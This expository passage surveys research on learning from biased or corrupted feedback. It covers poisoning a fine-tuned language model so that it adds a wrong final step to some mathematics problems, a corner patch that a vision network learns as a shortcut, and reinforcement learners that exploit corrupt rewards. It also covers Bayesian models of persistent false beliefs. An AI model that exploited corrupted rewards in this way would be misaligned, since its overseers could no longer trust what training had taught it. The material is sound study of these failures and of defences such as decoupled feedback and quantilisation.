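Zhang and colleagues call this a dynamic bias because the flips feed into the policy's next update. However, the chance of a flip doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the flips behave more like the random errors of the previous section. On average they multiply the advantage by $1 - 2p$, which is 0.4, 0 and −0.4 for $p$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When $p$ is 0.3, the average update still points in the right direction, and the robots mostly kept or improved their performance. When $p$ is 0.5, the updates are pure noise, which gradually erases what the policy has learned. When $p$ is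 0.7, the average update points in the wrong direction.

Flips with probability $p = 0.3$ scale the expected gradient by 0.4. This doesn't shift the fixed point, because the scaled gradient is still zero at the optimum. With $p = 0.7$, the expected gradient reverses sign, so training moves away from the optimum instead of settling near it.

These runs also do not show that learning had settled. The size of the policy updates showed that training continued without numerical breakdown, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not establish convergence. At $p = 0.5$, Hopper's average return fell from 1,388 after 500,000 biased steps to 494 after a million, so it was probably still falling.

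### Experiments with images

The image experiments come closer to the theory. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 30 passes through the data. They then added a faint 4×4-pixel patch to a corner of every training image of a car and continued training with all the labels still correct. The network learned to rely on the patch. The training loss kept falling, but accuracy on test images of cars, which had no patch, fell from about 90% to 78% after ten more passes and 62% after twenty. It was still 62% after fifty.

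The researchers changed labels with a probability of 0.5 in two cases, but this did more damage in one than in the other. When they flipped the labels of car images at random, accuracy on cars stayed between 92% and 94%. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those classes got fewer than 6% of the car images, so "car" was still by far the most common label for a car.

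In the other case, the wrong label depended on the network's own prediction. If the network recognised a car, the new label was the class it considered next most likely. If it misclassified the car, the new label was the wrong class it had predicted. Average accuracy on cars ended between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the bias lasted.

The errors did more harm here because the wrong label was always the most plausible alternative. An image of a car that looked somewhat like a truck would be labelled "car" about half the time and "truck" the other half, regardless of which one the network currently predicted. With the two labels nearly tied, the network could end up favouring either one, which may be why the results varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points.

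Not every dynamic bias was harmful. In another test, the researchers repeatedly took the images the network was least sure of and replaced their labels with its predictions. By the end they had changed up to 70% of the labels, yet accuracy on cars was still above 90% in all conditions. Many of the predictions were presumably correct, so replacing a label often introduced no error.

Validation data do not help if they have the same bias as the training data. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays for training and validation so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy patient from the back. The network was 97.9% accurate on the validation images but only 39.6% accurate on test images with the opposite pairing, which is worse than guessing.

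### Experiments with a language model

The language model experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, then altered the solutions to all problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. They kept the original reasoning but added a final step that multiplied the answer by 1.25. These altered solutions made up 40% of the new training set.

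| Biased training steps | Training loss | Accuracy on affected problem types | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

This is the clearest of the experiments. The loss flattened, accuracy on the affected problem types hardly changed after 3,000 steps, and most of the damage stayed within those types. The loss of 0.007, which would normally suggest successful training, may partly reflect memorisation, since 8,000 steps of eight examples each amount to about 22 passes through the 2,910 training examples.

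The model learned from its training data to add a wrong final step to a certain type of problem, but it did not necessarily become worse at mathematics. The researchers likewise conclude only that its final answers changed, not its underlying reasoning.

In another version, the model's answers influenced its later training data. After 200 steps on the altered solutions, the model answered the affected training problems every 500 steps, and each problem then had a one in five chance of an update. If the model's answer was close enough to either the correct or the altered one, the nearer of the two solutions became the new training example. The model could have restored the correct solutions by answering correctly, but its accuracy on the affected test problems was already down to 31.0% after the first 200 steps and fell to 13.4% by step 1,700. The initial bias had probably made the loop favour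 the altered answers, much as an early preference for option B made the reporter in the two-option example more biased towards B.

### What a learner can't infer

The researchers in these experiments knew the truth, so they could see the errors. Everitt and colleagues ask what a learner could find out without it. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Their corrupt-reward version adds a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward in state $s$ into the observed one. The learner does not know the true rewards or the corruption function, only a set of worlds it might be in.

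Their impossibility theorem, which limits every policy to at best half the regret of the worst one, has a short proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over $t$ steps in some world, let the best policy earn a true reward of $M$, the worst policy $m$, and the learner $G$. In the mirror world, where each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, the same behaviour earns $t - G$. The best policy there is the one that was worst before, and it earns $t - m$. The learner's regrets in the two worlds are therefore

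$$M - G \quad\text{and}\quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

They add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $\frac{1}{2}(M-m)$ or more. In the world with the largest possible gap between the best and worst policy, $M - m$ is the largest regret any policy can have.

The household robot, for example, might treat the shower's reward as probably false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could just as well be the false one.

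A learner that knew no observed reward was off by more than $\varepsilon$ could choose the state with the highest observed reward and lose at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because it fails in all their examples. In the shower and lagoon examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

A learner that maximises observed reward can fail badly even when only a limited number of states are corrupt, the learner can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common (for example, at least half of the potentially corrupt states give a reward of 0.5 or more). So can a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and tries to maximise true reward.

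Suppose a learner visits six states and observes rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. It will usually then judge one state to be the best, say state 6. But the observations would be the same if states 1 and 6 were corrupt and their true rewards were 1 and 1/6. In that case, the learner stays in state 6 forever and gets 5/6 less reward per step than it would in state 1. With more states, the loss per step can get arbitrarily close to 1.

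This is a worst case, and a learner with realistic initial probabilities may do well on average. But the Bayesian learner fails even though its hypotheses include the true world, because no observation could ever favour that world over the false one.

### Decoupled feedback

The learner is stuck in this example because it can find out a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the learner has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner can receive information about one state while it is in another. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower.

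In one example, there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on which state, if any, is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the learner can observe both states' rewards from each state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

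More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The learner can find all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, in which case most of the reports must be correct. If at most two states can be corrupt, observing each state from five different states is enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian learner's average regret per step then goes to zero, so it recovers even though the bias continues.

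Not every source of feedback meets this condition. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the true reward from the actions of a person who knows it. Those actions mostly provide information about nearby states, so there may be too few independent views. The researchers consider stories and human evaluators more promising, because stories can describe any situation from anywhere and an evaluator can judge a situation after the robot has returned to a safe laboratory.

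The majority vote works because the error depends on where the learner is when it receives the report. This assumption models a broken sensor well but a shared misconception poorly. If all the evaluators believe that flattering answers are better, asking five of them instead of one only makes the learner more confident in the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational human behaviour or a biased choice of stories would need different assumptions.

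### Quantilisation

A learner with no better feedback can still reduce the damage by not always choosing the option with the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. If corrupt states are a small part of that group, the agent will probably pick a good state.

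Let $\rho$ be the largest possible share of corrupt states. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, at least a share $1-\delta$ of all states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $\rho/(1-\delta)$. The other states pay at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\,\Big(1 - \frac{\rho}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

A high threshold excludes poor states but leaves a smaller group, in which corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\rho}$, which limits the regret to $1 - (1-\sqrt{\rho})^2$ per step. This limit rises quickly with corruption, from about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt to 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%.

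Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The researchers compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and with a "softmax" version that chooses actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

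| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better when there were several goal tiles, though individual runs varied widely because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. With a single goal tile and the high threshold, it did little better than Q-learning. The simple theory does not explain this result, because an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given an average true reward of 0.45.

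Softmax Q-learning also acts randomly, but this helped much less. Random actions do not protect a learner if it still gives the corrupt state the highest value, or if many different actions lead there. For the same reason, a quantilising agent that can't stay in one place should not pick at random from all policies with a high observed reward, since many of them may exploit the same error. Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses between policies that get their rewards from different states, but it is impractical because it must first evaluate every possible fixed policy.

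Unlike quantilisation, another approach tries to identify the corrupt states by looking for suspicious rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. In two small test environments, PPO trained on the corrupt reward reached an average true reward of 48, while an agent that identified the corrupt states reached 64. That agent took about 10 times as many episodes in one environment, and 22 times as many in the other, as PPO took to learn the wrong behaviour. It took roughly twice as many as a learner with access to the true reward. This approach would not detect a bias that doesn't change sharply between neighbouring states, like that of the thermometer that always reads five degrees too high.

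### Rare biases and the number of samples

A bias that affects only a few situations might seem especially hard to detect. Suppose people compare pairs of answers, and the learner must determine from their choices which of two worlds it is in. On a share $\alpha$ of the questions, people prefer the first answer with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac{1}{2}-\varepsilon$ in the other. On all other questions, the feedback has the same distribution in both worlds.

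Each comparison on a relevant question provides a small amount of information, measured by the KL divergence between the two worlds' feedback. This is $\kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$, or about $8\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. If both worlds are equally likely at the start, a standard inequality shows that after $n$ comparisons the chance of choosing the wrong world is at least

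$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}.$$

Because $n$ is the number of comparisons, this formula allows the error to shrink exponentially as data accumulate. The learner therefore does not need exponentially many comparisons. Solving for $n$ gives a requirement of the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, which grows only in proportion to how rare the relevant questions are.

The learner needs many comparisons, but not exponentially many. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs at least about 2,000 to reduce the chance of error to 5%. A majority vote over 150 relevant comparisons is guaranteed to be enough, and the learner will see that many in about 15,000 comparisons.

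If the learner can select the relevant questions before asking anyone, it needs only the 150 comparisons. If it can't recognise them even afterwards, it can still average all the answers, provided that people are evenly split on the other questions. The average then differs from one half by only $\alpha\varepsilon = 0.001$, so a 95% guarantee takes about 1.5 million comparisons. This number is of the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$, which is still not exponential.

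All these figures assume the learner knows what feedback to expect in each world. If people might be right about the relevant questions in one world and wrong in the other, both worlds can produce identical feedback. The KL divergence is then zero, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds, as in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. If people are consistently right or consistently wrong about these questions, a single reliable answer to one of them from an outside source could show the learner which world it is in.

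## How a Bayesian learner keeps or leaves a false belief

When new evidence arrives, a Bayesian learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This rule doesn't protect old beliefs from new evidence, but a false belief can still last if the learner isn't considering the true hypothesis, misreads the evidence, or stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

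### When the truth is among the hypotheses

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes a teacher who wants to know which of two pupils, Marta and Bart, is smarter. Suppose Marta is smarter, the teacher starts with no opinion, and each test result favours the smarter pupil with probability 0.7. A result in Marta's favour then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the teacher's log-odds that she is smarter, and a result in Bart's favour subtracts the same amount. Since 70% of the results favour Marta, the log-odds rise by 0.34 per test on average.

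Suppose someone swaps the names on the first 50 tests. The log-odds fall by about 17 on average, which leaves the teacher favoring Bart at odds of roughly 23 million to one. If the next 50 tests carry the right names, they raise the log-odds by about 17 and bring her back to even odds. Another 14 make her 99% sure of Marta. These are averages, and chance could easily make the recovery 20 tests longer or shorter. However extreme her false belief was, correctly named tests shift the log-odds as much as swapped ones did, because she gives both the same weight.

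An initial prejudice has the same effect as having already seen contrary results. If the teacher starts with odds of a million to one against Marta, she needs about 41 honest tests to reach even odds. If she starts by giving Marta a probability of exactly zero, no number of tests will change it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

### When the truth is missing

A learner's model is misspecified if none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but the learner considers only two possibilities, 30% heads and 60% heads. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 to the log-odds of the 60% hypothesis, and each tail subtracts ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. The average change is +0.067 per toss, so after 1,000 tosses the learner is practically certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

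Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of observing $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

$$D(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_x p^*(x)\,\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

Each independent observation changes the log-odds between two hypotheses by the log of their likelihood ratio. By the law of large numbers, the average change tends to the difference between the hypotheses' KL divergences from the true distribution, so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially. A Bayesian learner therefore ends up certain of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, whether or not it is true. For the coin, the divergences are 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis, which gives the difference of 0.067 above.

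The learner could notice that the 60% hypothesis fits the data poorly, since 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations below the expected 600. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so someone has to check the fit separately and extend the list.

Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes can also help. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and a smaller part each time (for example, $1/n$ of the way at the $n$th observation). The paper proves that the learner's predictions approach the best mixture of its hypotheses. In the coin example, this learner ends up with a probability of one third for 30% heads and two thirds for 60%, which together predict heads half the time. Its predictions are then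 right, although it still divides its belief between two false hypotheses.

### A bias that fits the data perfectly

In other cases there is no misfit to notice. Suppose a quantity has a true value of 1, and an instrument reports it with random noise of standard deviation 1 and a bias of +0.3. A learner that assumes the instrument is unbiased will estimate the value at about 1.3. After $n$ reports, its uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the truth lies $0.3\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from its estimate, which is 3 after 100 reports and 30 after 10,000. The KL divergence at 1.3 is zero, because an unbiased instrument measuring a value of 1.3 would produce the same distribution of reports.

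Even if the instrument then starts to work properly, this learner recovers slowly. After 10,000 biased reports and 10,000 unbiased ones, its estimate is 1.15, still 21 standard deviations from the true value. It gives the old reports full weight because its model assumes the instrument never changes.

An obvious remedy is to treat the bias as a second unknown. The learner then estimates a value $v$ and a bias $b$, but the reports depend only on the sum $v + b$. Suppose that before seeing any data it expects both to be around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_b$. After unlimited reports, it knows that the sum is 1.3, and its estimate of the value is

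$$1.3 \times \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

If both standard deviations are 1, it attributes half of the sum to each and puts the value at 0.65, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.71 that further reports cannot reduce. A learner that trusts the instrument more might start with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the bias. It would put the value at 1.29, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and be nearly as wrong as the learner that ignored the possibility of bias. The extra parameter makes a learner's uncertainty more realistic, but the learner's initial assumptions alone determine how it divides the sum.

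These two learners agreed before they saw any data and came to disagree after seeing the same reports. In a related problem, the data have fewer dimensions than the model that generates them. Loh and Phelan (2017) show in *Dimensionality and Disagreement* that people with different initial beliefs may then disagree forever about identical data, and more strongly the more data they see. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues are an extreme case, in which every set of observed rewards has two opposite explanations.

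The learner needs an anchor, which is evidence that depends on the value and the bias in a different way from the first instrument's reports. A hundred measurements with a second instrument known to be accurate would give the value, and therefore the bias, to within about 0.1. If the bias is the same for everything the first instrument measures, the learner can subtract it from all that instrument's later reports.

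### Misreading contrary evidence

So far the learner has taken each report at face value. In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias, the evidence is sound but the learner misreads some of it. The teacher reads test results correctly while she has no favourite. Once she favours one pupil, she mistakes each contrary result for a supporting one with probability $q$. She doesn't know she does this, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

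Suppose that each result favours the smarter pupil with probability $\theta$, and that the teacher has come to favour the wrong one. A share $1-\theta$ of the results supports her error, and she reads those correctly. The other results contradict it, but she misreads a share $q$ of them. Her false belief therefore tends to grow stronger if

$$(1-\theta) + q\,\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

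The threshold is 0.29 at $\theta = 0.7$. It falls to 0.17 with weaker evidence ($\theta = 0.6$) and rises to 0.44 with stronger evidence ($\theta = 0.9$).

Below the threshold, the teacher always recovers, but more slowly than if she misread nothing. If she misreads a fifth of the contrary results, she needs about 3.3 times as many tests. Above the threshold, she may never recover. With $q = 0.5$, 65% of the results she sees appear to confirm her error. If the wrong pupil leads by one result in her count, the chance that the pupils ever tie again is 0.35/0.65, or 54%. If the lead is five, the chance is that ratio to the fifth power, or 4.5%. About 19% of teachers who start with no opinion become permanently convinced of the wrong answer, even with an unlimited number of honest tests.

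Someone who knows about the bias can draw better conclusions from the same record. Suppose that $q$ is 0.5 and that the teacher has read three results as favouring Bart, then two as favouring Marta. By her count Bart leads by one, so she is 70% sure that he is smarter. But she may have misread the second and third results, since she already favoured Bart by then. Each of them should multiply the odds in Bart's favour by only 0.85/0.65 = 1.3, where an unbiased reading would multiply them by 2.3. The two results for Marta keep their full weight, because the teacher never misreads a result in Marta's favour while she favours Bart. The correct probability that Marta is smarter is therefore 58%.

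The bias can also make a belief too weak. Rabin and Schrag point out that a teacher who has only recently switched to favouring Marta was probably misreading evidence for Marta until then, so the teacher has more reason to believe in Marta than she realises.

A learner could repair much of this damage by rereading the original evidence, if it still has it. *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2013) analyses people who interpret each ambiguous signal in the light of their current belief and then remember only the interpretation, so they have no original evidence to reread. This method saves effort, and the paper shows that it is optimal for someone who cares little enough about the future.

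Rabin and Schrag base their assumption on psychological experiments. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same studies of whether it deters crime, and each group became more convinced of its own view. Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical material about the accident at Three Mile Island and a false military alert. Of the supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less favourable, while 45% of the opponents became more opposed and 7% less opposed.

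These results fit the model, but they don't prove that people misread evidence. The beliefs of the two learners who trusted an instrument to different degrees also diverged after they saw the same data, even though both followed Bayes' rule. Supporters and opponents may likewise have started with different views about which studies to trust.

### Trust that feeds on itself

People often judge a source by its reports and judge those reports by how much they trust the source. In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) argue that this circularity can prevent a Bayesian learner from learning, a condition they call interpretive blindness.

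In their example, a learner follows one source and has two hypotheses about it. The favourable hypothesis gives each new piece of the source's testimony a probability of 0.8, and the sceptical one gives it 0.2. The learner starts with a probability of 0.6 for the favourable hypothesis. Each piece of testimony multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by four, so its probability rises to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99, even though the learner never compares the source with anything else.

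Asher and Hunter note that the instalments may repeat earlier content. This is a weak point in the argument if the learner is supposed to be rational, because a source that repeats itself would do so whether or not it is reliable. A careful Bayesian would therefore not count the repetition as new evidence. The assumption that learners do count it is more plausible as a description of people who hear the same claims many times a day.

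Two further assumptions prevent the learner from recovering. The first is that the learner comes to believe its source covers everything relevant. The more it then trusts the source, the less probable it considers any claim the source leaves out, and that probability approaches zero as trust approaches certainty. The second is that the source's authors can find a reply to every objection, a property Asher and Hunter call argumentative completeness. They argue that any general rules the learner might have for judging sources, such as distrusting those that cannot answer criticism, fail if the source has this property.

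An interpretively blind learner is worse off than the learner with the biased instrument, because it would dismiss a measurement from an accurate second instrument for coming from a different source. The learner with the biased instrument would accept that measurement and correct its belief.

### Correcting for a known bias

People who recognise a bias may still not correct for all of it. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people play the manager of an art gallery. In each round, the player chose between two paintings, and an art agency estimated the selling price of the chosen one. Some agencies' estimates were on average \$3 too high, some \$3 too low and some accurate, all with random variation of \$3. In the first 24 rounds with a pair of agencies, players also saw the true price, so they could learn each agency's bias. In the next 48 rounds,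 with new paintings, they saw only the estimates, although their bonus still depended on the true prices.

The researchers fitted a learning model to the players' choices to estimate how much they corrected for the agencies' biases. Compared with how they treated accurate agencies, players subtracted about \$1.90 from estimates that were \$3 too high and added about \$0.95 to those that were \$3 too low. These corrections left roughly a third of the upward bias and two thirds of the downward bias in place. Players were also more likely to choose a painting again after an agency that overestimated prices had priced it.

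Players also misjudged accurate agencies, tending to think an accurate agency's estimates were too low if its partner's were too high, and vice versa. In a short conference paper with the same title, Moran, Vidal-Perez and Dolan (2025) report that this error appeared only after the second phase, in which players no longer saw true prices, and not after the first.

The revised version of the study, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, offers an explanation for both errors. While players learn the value of the paintings, they also keep revising their beliefs about the agencies, adjusting both to reduce the gap between the estimates and their expectations. In the second phase, they have nothing independent to check these beliefs against. If one agency is \$3 too high and the other is accurate, their estimates are the same as they would be if every painting were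 worth \$1.50 more and the agencies were \$1.50 too high and \$1.50 too low. A player whose beliefs shift from the first possibility towards the second will undercorrect for the biased agency and think that the accurate one is biased in the opposite direction.

Telling people that information is false may not be enough either. In a doctoral thesis, Razi reports that people continued to learn from information explicitly marked as false.

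### Beliefs that stop their own correction

A learner can keep a false belief if that belief leads it to stop gathering evidence, even if its feedback is honest, it has the right hypotheses and it doesn't tend to misread. The learner in the two-option example stopped trying the better option after a run of false reports. Bad luck can have the same effect when the reports are honest.

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, imagines someone who can walk home through tall grass, which may hide a snake, or take a long detour. Only those who cross the grass find out whether there was a snake. Suppose the detour carries a loss of 6, meeting a snake a loss of 10, and an undisturbed crossing no loss. The walker initially considers every probability of a snake equally likely, which gives an average probability of 1/2 and an expected loss of 5 from crossing, so the walker crosses. If there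 is a snake, the estimated probability rises to 2/3 and the expected loss to 6.7. A walker who plans only one trip ahead now takes the detour, learns nothing from it, and takes it every day after that. If snakes are really there on 20% of days, a fifth of all walkers give up after their first crossing and take a loss of 6 per trip for the rest of their lives, although crossing would carry an average loss of only 2.

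A walker who plans further ahead will risk more crossings, because what they learn is useful later. But De Lara shows that even the optimal strategy can end in permanent avoidance. The walker switches to avoidance only right after a bad outcome, when they overestimate the probability of an unlikely danger. Economists call stopping for good with a false belief incomplete learning. In 1974, Michael Rothschild showed that a shop experimenting with prices may settle permanently on the wrong one even if it follows the best possible strategy. Stopping is rational because further testing would cost the shop more than it expects to gain.

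Incomplete learning leaves more underestimates than overestimates, because a learner keeps testing the options it overrates and avoids those it underrates. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias arises even if a bad impression only makes the learner try an option less often.

In his example, the payoffs from an option are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice. If the average payoff is positive, it tries the option ten more times, and if the average is negative, only once more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

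When the average of the first two trials is positive, its mean is about 0.56. Those trials are then 2 of 12, so they contribute 0.56 × 2/12 = 0.09 to the final estimate. When the first average is negative, its mean is about −0.56, and the two trials are 2 of 3, so they contribute −0.38. The later trials average zero in both cases. The two cases are equally likely, so the final estimate averages −0.14. Although no individual report was wrong and the learners only took averages, 58.7% of them end up with a negative estimate.

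Denrell proves that this bias occurs for any distribution of payoffs if better first impressions always lead to more trials. The bias reverses if the learner takes more trials after a bad start. A Bayesian learner, which allows for the size of its sample, has no bias on average over the range of options it might face. But when payoffs and initial beliefs are normally distributed, most such learners end up below the average, and a minority end up far enough above it to balance them. In all these cases, the bias fades if the learner keeps sampling and becomes permanent only if the learner stops, as the walker does.

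### Berk-Nash equilibrium

A learner with a misspecified model can keep a false belief even while it continues to collect relevant evidence. According to Berk's theorem, the learner settles on the hypothesis closest to its data. But if its actions affect which data it sees, they also affect which hypothesis is closest, and that hypothesis determines its next actions.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point of this loop. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of the time that the learner takes action $x$. Let $Q(\cdot\,|\,x)$ be the true distribution of consequences after that action and $Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. The learner is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its actions are the best ones given its belief, and its belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise

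$$\sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\big).$$

One of their examples comes from a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches the next performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's words have no effect. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. The instructor assumes the next performance will equal the last one plus some effect of the praise or criticism.

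Suppose the instructor at first praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one. On average, performances improve by 0.80 after criticism and decline by 0.80 after praise, so the instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. It then seems worth criticising some good performances too. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, such dishonesty carries a penalty proportional to how good the performance was. If the penalty is twice the performance, the instructor now criticises everything below 0.80.

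The instructor now praises only excellent performances, so the apparent harm from praise rises to 1.37, while the apparent benefit of criticism falls to 0.37. This widens the gap between the two, and the instructor becomes slightly harsher still. The process settles when the instructor criticises everything below about 0.88, which is 81% of all performances. The data then support the belief that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 and that criticism raises it by 0.33.

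### Misguided learning

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) studied a similar loop that begins with overconfidence. According to the summary in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019), a person's overconfidence in their own ability distorts what they learn about something else that determines their best action.

Suppose that a person's output is $a + \varphi e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ plus random noise, where $a$ is ability, $e$ is effort and $\varphi$ is the return on effort. The best effort level equals $\varphi$. The true return is 1, but the person overestimates their ability by 0.24 and never questions it. At an effort of 1, the results are 0.24 lower than they should be by the person's reckoning. The only explanation the model allows is a lower return, so the person estimates it at 0.76 and cuts effort to match. With less effort,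 the same shortfall of 0.24 requires a larger cut in the estimated return, to $1 - 0.24/0.76 = 0.68$. The estimate and the effort go on falling together until both reach 0.60. (These steps use only the most recent results. A person who averages over all past results gets to the same point more slowly.)

If the person had stopped at the first wrong estimate, 0.76, output would have been about 0.03 below the best possible level, but by the end of the loop it is 0.08 below. If the overestimate is more than 0.25, the loop never settles at a positive level of effort, and the person eventually gives up.

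### When beliefs settle, cycle or escape

Whether a false belief lasts depends on the evidence the learner gets by acting on it. Suppose a learner is convinced that one of two options succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. It always chooses the option it thinks is more likely to be the better one. A success rate above about 60% is then evidence that the chosen option is the better one, and a lower rate is evidence that the other one is.

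| True success rate of A | True success rate of B | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | The learner always ends up with A |
| 55% | 58% | It keeps switching, and chooses A about 30% of the time |
| 65% | 68% | It settles permanently on either A or B |

In the first case, a learner that mistakenly favours B corrects its error, because B's results count against B. In the second, each option's results count against it as soon as the learner adopts it, so the learner's belief never settles. It spends more time on B because the evidence against B builds up more slowly. In the third, both options do well enough to confirm whichever belief the learner holds. It may stay with A forever, certain that B succeeds only half the time, with a true success rate three percentage points lower than B would give it.

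In 1991, Nyarko gave an example of a learner that switches between actions forever. For such cases, Esponda and colleagues track the share of time the learner has spent on each action. They show that this share determines which hypotheses the learner's beliefs concentrate on, and that it often settles even when the learner keeps switching. In the second case above, it settles at 30%, a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

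Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, show that with two actions, the share of time the learner spends on each action always settles at an equilibrium, provided that the learner looks only one step ahead and its hypotheses avoid certain exact ties. With three or more actions, these shares may never settle.

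A learner may also never reach a particular equilibrium. The third case has an equilibrium in which the learner chooses A 62% of the time and both hypotheses fit equally well. But if A's share rises slightly by chance, the evidence favours A and the learner chooses A even more often, moving away from the equilibrium.

### What forced exploration can repair

Forcing a learner to keep exploring corrects incomplete learning. If the walker who met a snake on the first crossing has to cross again and finds none, the estimated chance of a snake falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and crossing becomes worthwhile again. As long as the forced crossings continue, no run of bad luck can permanently stop the walker from learning.

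Exploration helps much less when the learner's model is misspecified. In the third case of the table, suppose the learner has settled on A but has to choose B in 10% of trials. Even after an unlimited number of trials in which B succeeds 68% of the time, it will still conclude that B's true rate is 50%. Its model allows only one good option, and the evidence from A outweighs the evidence from B because A has nine times as many trials. The learner would have to explore in about 38% of all trials to switch to B. A learner that kept a separate average for each option would find the better one with any fixed rate of exploration.

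Similarly, if the instructor tosses a coin to choose between praise and criticism in 10% of cases but pools all the results, the apparent advantage of criticism falls only from 1.76 to 1.43. The coin-toss cases alone would show no difference between the two, because the choice there doesn't depend on the previous performance. This exploration therefore helps little unless the instructor knows to analyse those cases separately.

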